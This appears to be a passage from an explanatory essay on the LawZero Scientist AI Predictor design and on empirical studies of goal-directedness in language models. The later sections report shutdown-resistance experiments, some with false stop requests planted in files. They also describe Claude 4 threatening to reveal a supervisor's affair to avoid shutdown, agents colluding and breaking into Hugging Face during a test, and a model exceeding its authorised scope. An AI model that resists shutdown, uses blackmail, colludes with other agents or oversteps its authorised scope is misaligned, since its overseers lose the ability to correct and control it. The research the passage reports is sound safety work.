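| The company will say next month that the product is safe | 91% |
| The product is safe | 17% |

A system trained only to continue the company's press releases would learn to answer the first query. The Predictor has to answer both, although most of its data is things people have said. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to include "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone claims X. They expect the Predictor to learn what "X is true" means because one fact can explain many records. For example, a faulty product would explain the laboratory's report, the customers' complaints and perhaps a later recall.

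This is an assumption, and it looks weakest where nearly everyone repeats the same mistake. In those cases, "most people believe X" and "X is true" are about equally good explanations of what people say, and there may be few measurements to separate the two. Bengio and colleagues propose testing a trained Predictor with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact. They specify what the software that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide an algorithm for it. The software would have to label an enormous amount of text, and if it labelled a false claim as a fact, the Predictor would treat that claim as settled.

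### Learning from a fixed record

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point and given data. The starting point, P₀, assigns a probability to every causal model of the world that one can write down, and favours shorter ones. For a statement y in a context x, and a fixed dataset D, the target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

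Nobody can calculate this exactly for such a large collection of models, so a neural network approximates it. The network's training loss is zero only if it matches the target on every query. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several explanations.

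Bengio and colleagues call the target honest because it depends only on the starting probabilities and the data, not on the effects an answer would have. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. In the banking example, the Predictor would get no reward for its forecast of 99 per cent coming true, because the dataset was complete before it published anything. If the bank fails, the failure can become an ordinary record in a later Predictor's data. MONA stopped rewarding an agent for later steps but still rewarded it for an overseer's approval, whereas this design removes that reward too. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the requirement,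 even if it trained each version correctly.

Unlike Byrnes's oracle, the Predictor can model the effects of its own answers. Asked what would happen if a particular forecast were published, it should answer as accurately as it would any other question. It differs from an agent in that its training gives it no reason to prefer one result to another.

The formal definition of this property uses symmetry. If we swap two possible futures throughout, and both fit the same past and were equally likely beforehand, consequence-invariant training must work in exactly the same way, because it does not favour either. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one place up or down at each step. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the number will move up, the number then moves up with that probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so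 the Predictor could steer the number through its choice of forecast.

A Predictor steering the number towards +10 from any position would publish 75 per cent whenever the number was below +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. But up and down are mirror images here, so if a Predictor with the required symmetry publishes 75 per cent at +5, it must publish 25 per cent at −5. From −5, the number would then tend to move away from +10. The symmetry therefore rules out steering towards +10 from every position, but it doesn't rule out steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. How much protection this gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries there are, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor is bound to make lopsided mistakes.

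### Acting on a prediction

Ordinary code outside the Predictor, called the scaffold, puts questions to it and releases or withholds the answers. In the banking example, the scaffold would find two forecasts that remain accurate after publication, 10 and 99 per cent. A written rule could make it choose the less harmful one. The system would still influence the bank's future, but through a rule that people can read and change.

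The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

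The formal rule compares the odds of harm with and without an answer, and the scaffold withholds any answer that would raise those odds by more than a set factor. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent without the answer and 30 per cent with it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42. But small increases can accumulate. If each of 100 answers raises the odds by 5 per cent, and these effects multiply, the chance of harm rises from 1 per cent to about 57 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk from each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the total. Developers would need to show separately that the total is limited, or give the system a fixed budget of risk.

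A scaffold can also run an agent. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold then allows or blocks the installation. Lu and Bengio treat this as one layer of protection, alongside independent monitoring and limits on the agent's permissions.

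### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated a harm could get past it. The main theorem in the 2026 paper, Theorem 5.26, concerns how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. The theorem states that, at any step of training,

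probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that random initial settings could produce are grouped by their training loss. R is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the proportion within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions already supply most of what it needs. The theorem assumes that C is finite but doesn't show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues defend this with less formal arguments.

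They expect R to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion that would make all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. This reasoning does not apply to a harm that needs only one wrong answer.

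Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause. If a Predictor has learned that flattery is harmless, that single mistake may lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. The proportion of dangerous Predictors could then be closer to one in a hundred. Drexler's AI critics had the same weakness when they were copies of one model. A hidden goal would also be a common cause, since it could lead a Predictor to make every error needed to achieve that goal.

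The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, through some other feature they share. That seems a good reason to expect less danger than from a system trained on results. But goal-directed reasoning could still develop because it helps the network predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such reasoning would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors, which the loss penalises and which they expect to be rare among Predictors with the same loss. The argument therefore depends again on the size of R.

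Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers also couldn't estimate R for accurate Predictors just by sampling initial networks, because random settings almost never produce an accurate Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to study rare states.

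The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates rather than by actual outcomes. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, the posterior may assign a low probability to harm, and so will a Predictor that matches it perfectly. The argument does not cover such errors, deliberate misuse by people, interactions among Predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of one. The developers must also specify the harm in words, though the Predictor can allow for several interpretations.

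### Criticism and testing

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven approaches to AI safety by asking what conditions could make each one fail. They studied the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, before the formal argument appeared, and think it avoids several problems that affect commonly used methods. For example, a system without goals has no reason to fake good behaviour during training so that it can pursue different goals later.

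However, they expect it to be much less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong incentives not to use it. They also think agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system. The design would then lose much of the advantage they see in it, which depends on the system having no goals. Even a system without goals might manipulate people or help someone who wanted to do harm.

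In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer the point about capability by arguing that sorting the data adds information without removing any, so a good Predictor could still do what a language model does with the same data and computing power. They haven't shown this in practice. Their scaffold could search databases or run programs, but they leave the design of a full agent to later work. Some customers will probably press for one.

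Another difficulty is that a network may contain knowledge it doesn't express. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The Explainer helps by making the system state its reasons in sentences, which people can check and the Predictor must rate consistently. Bengio and colleagues concede that some knowledge might never appear in this form. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims only that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. For a guardrail, though, withholding knowledge of a danger could be as harmful as lying about it.

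Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He has told 80,000 Hours that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. These changes are large, because under the 2026 paper's specification the Predictor should not start from an existing language model. Developers would have to train it from scratch, and nobody yet has an algorithm to label the training data.

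The paper doesn't report results from a trained Predictor. LawZero's July statement announcing it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes experiments as proposals. A cheaper first test, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a source of evidence, would be to train an existing language model further with the new objective and labelled data, and see whether it became more accurate and less deceptive. However, that model would already have learned to imitate people.

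Dung and Mai thought publicly funded projects might be better placed than private companies to accept a safer but less capable system. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero C$300 million, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to spend it on more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, which it says it needs to do the research at scale.

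## How far deployed models act like agents with goals

LawZero wants to train its predictor from scratch because it expects ordinary training to give language models unintended goals. Researchers have looked for such goals in commercial models by asking them to choose between outcomes, studying the pattern of their mistakes, and telling them to stop in the middle of a task.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

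According to the coherence arguments, capable systems would choose as if they had a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer, and it had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any bias towards one position.

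The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so software picked the pairs that seemed most informative and fitted a statistical model to the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With invented numbers, if x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.2, and both have a spread of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 87 per cent of the time.

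Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were circular, like the fruit trader's, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would make them circular in 25 per cent. Larger models also assigned a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. They tended to value intermediate situations by their likely outcomes.

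Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is weaker here. The fitted utilities apply to states of the world and can predict answers that the researchers didn't use to fit them, so the predictions could have been wrong.

Utilities fitted to a model's forced choices predict its behaviour less well outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60 per cent of cases. The answer also depends on how researchers ask. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, but the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Researchers can't tell from this method which answer is the real preference, or whether there is one.

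Averaging over the two orders gives a model that always answers "A" a score of 50 per cent on every pair, the same as a model that rates the outcomes equally good. A forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley wants to build into agents. To find a gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model still chose at random. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that preferences become transitive with scale than that they become complete.

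Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to large reversals, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument about keeping one's goals. But the models were again only answering questions, and the researchers say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

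### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A forced choice takes one letter, but a dangerous agent would have to pursue its goal through a long series of steps. If it had the wrong goal, its failures should tend in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is 10, so the error is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

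They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question or task. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from inconsistency between its answers. This could have been because harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

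Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error that came from inconsistency fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

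The inconsistent share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the share rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although both kinds of error fall.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems reasonable for hard tasks where training rewarded the right thing. But inconsistent answers don't imply inconsistent goals. A student who guesses differently each time she sees a hard exam question may want to pass just as much every time. The researchers believe the rewards behind their tasks were broadly correct. Where the reward is wrong, they worry that most errors would become consistent as models improve. Reward hacking is a failure caused by a wrong reward, so their results give little reassurance about it.

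Averaging several answers reduces inconsistent error. In a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An agent that deletes files or sends messages usually can't use averaging, because it can't undo those actions and try again.

### Measuring effort towards a goal

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) was an early attempt to measure goal-directedness more directly. Xu and Rivera compared the probability of getting a policy by optimising a random reward with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. A high ratio means that a goal helps to explain the behaviour, much as in the definition proposed in reply to Shah in 2019. In artificial worlds with ten states, policies with high ratios tended to keep more options open and to stay in the same state less often.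 Xu and Rivera then tried a related method on the language model Llama-2-7B. A classifier could tell whether fine-tuning had scored the model on one word fragment in each text or on all of them. This shows that different kinds of training leave recognisable traces in a network, but it falls well short of showing that the network has a goal.

A team that included Rohin Shah separated goal-directedness from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it has been given:

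goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Random choices give a tower of about 15 centimetres. If a model's abilities would allow 17.5 centimetres on average and it achieves 17, it gains 2 of the possible 2.5 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.8. A less capable model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

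The model isn't told the heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. One reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is off by 0.2. To find out what a model could do, the researchers asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder who makes the same estimation errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

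Most of the eight models performed below their own abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score measures a fairly general property of a model.

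Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model might score poorly because training has taught it to be brief, so a low score doesn't rule out other goals. They tested models available in early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. We can't infer much from these scores about the agents of 2026, which can work on one task for hours.

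*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent coped well with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal, and with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally difficult. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task could still distract it. A maximiser of the kind Omohundro described would not have this weakness.

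### Shutdown in the middle of a task

A more specific prediction of instrumental convergence is that an agent with unfinished work will resist being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested this on thirteen models, in an experiment that Thorstad describes in detail. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

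The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when it gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

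Thorstad isn't surprised that the models often resisted shutdown when they weren't instructed to allow it, because they had been told to complete a task and given no indication that shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He also points out that the experiment covered a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained with the instruction came from one model.

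Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test to find out why models resisted. They used a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Even looking through the files first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the prompt told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
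| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and complying means running the command | 100% |
| The same, and the model will then be wiped and replaced | 100% |

When the model failed to comply, its written reasoning was about how to finish the maths problems or save its answers. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the request came after the work was finished, Gemini always complied. The clearer instructions also removed resistance in 500 runs each with o3 and o4-mini. Even a thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the team didn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. The other group's clarified prompts worked less well in the team's own test.

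### Interrupting recorded work

Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model how it would continue, whereas both of the previous experiments used a situation built for the purpose. The recordings came from software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and real conversations between programmers and coding agents in SWE-chat. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each source, with six kinds of request at ten points in the work, for a total of 63,000 tests.

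A real agent has to consider whether a request to stop comes from its operator or from an attacker. The experiment therefore let the models ask to check a digital signature on the request. They could also stop, postpone or refuse, and carrying on with the task counted as non-compliance.

With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Before adding the check, the researchers had run a smaller version without it. They had also hidden false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent would read during a task, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench show how much the models differed:

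| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with check | Ignored or refused a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
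| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a low rate of resistance can mean that a model obeys anyone. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the false ones, so an attacker could halt its work by planting a sentence in a file. Claude Fable 5 had the opposite problem until it could verify requests. It then always complied on this benchmark. Uncertainty about who was asking probably explains much of that change, but the version with the check also reminded models about verification and listed stopping as an available action, which may have contributed.

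Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request, which accounted for 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another, Kimi received a warning about its computing budget with an instruction to stop immediately, and took this as a reason to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

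A separate model sorted the explanations that agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious (38.6 per cent), followed by the task taking priority (22.0 per cent). On SWE-chat, agents said the task took priority in 25.8 per cent of cases. In another 18.5 per cent, they agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks like a simple mistake. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that these explanations don't establish why a model carried on.

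The models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.975 for Terminal-Bench and 0.788 for SWE-chat, the latter close to the 0.807 they gave transcripts of real use. It is therefore harder to attribute the SWE-chat results to the models recognising a test.

All the tasks involved software, and the researchers blocked any further commands, so no model could have sabotaged a real shutdown. An agent that persuaded its operator never to press the button would also have scored as fully compliant.

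### Self-preservation, task completion or confusion

The Google DeepMind team found that the models didn't resist more when shutdown meant permanent deletion, and didn't resist at all once the work was done. We would expect both kinds of resistance if the models valued their own survival. The results fit better with models that were trying to finish a task and didn't know which instruction took priority. A researcher from the original experiment later reported agreeing with a member of the Google DeepMind team that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. Confusion about priority can't explain every case, because some models in the later tests had verified a plain request to stop and still put the task first.

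Thorstad also describes an experiment whose result is harder to explain by unclear instructions. Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the emails supplied both a motive and a means, the experiment shows that the model could do this under those conditions, but doesn't measure how often it would in ordinary use.

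A system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists only so that it can win more games. One critic of the Google DeepMind analysis argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths task is reasoning the same way. Such a model could have a different goal in every conversation and still arrive at the same subgoals. If so, an instruction to allow shutdown would suppress one of these subgoals but leave others, such as acquiring resources or hiding information.

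A defender of the analysis replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt differs importantly from one it keeps across conversations. He thought avoiding the worst behaviour becomes fairly tractable if developers can write a limit in plain words and models reliably rank it above their task. The critic expected this to get harder as developers train models on longer tasks. These experiments can't settle the disagreement, because none of them varied the length of the training tasks while keeping everything else the same.

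### Incidents in 2026

Deployed agents sometimes do something unwanted before anyone has clearly asked them to stop. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, a bounded task with an end and a score, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed interested in how the test was scored, which looks more like trying to complete a task than trying to preserve themselves.

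The attack counts against Drexler's claim that bounded tasks don't produce convergent subgoals, at least when only the task is bounded. It is weaker evidence against his fuller design, which also limits resources and side effects, but it shows that designers can't assume a limit will hold just because they specified it. Drexler also thought collusion would be fragile among systems with different training and opposed tasks. These agents all came from one company and were taking the same kind of test, so they had few of the differences he was relying on.

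In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. An authorised scope is about the simplest norm an agent can have, because somebody has stated it and the agent doesn't need to infer it from its surroundings or other people's behaviour. An agent might exceed its scope because it misunderstands the limit, in which case clearer wording could help. It might also do so because it ranks the task above the limit, and then developers would have to change what training rewards.

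OpenAI's decision is also some evidence against the argument that competition will favour whatever gets results, because the company gave up a planned release over how its model behaved. It is less clear that companies will keep doing this when a rival is ready to release a similar model.
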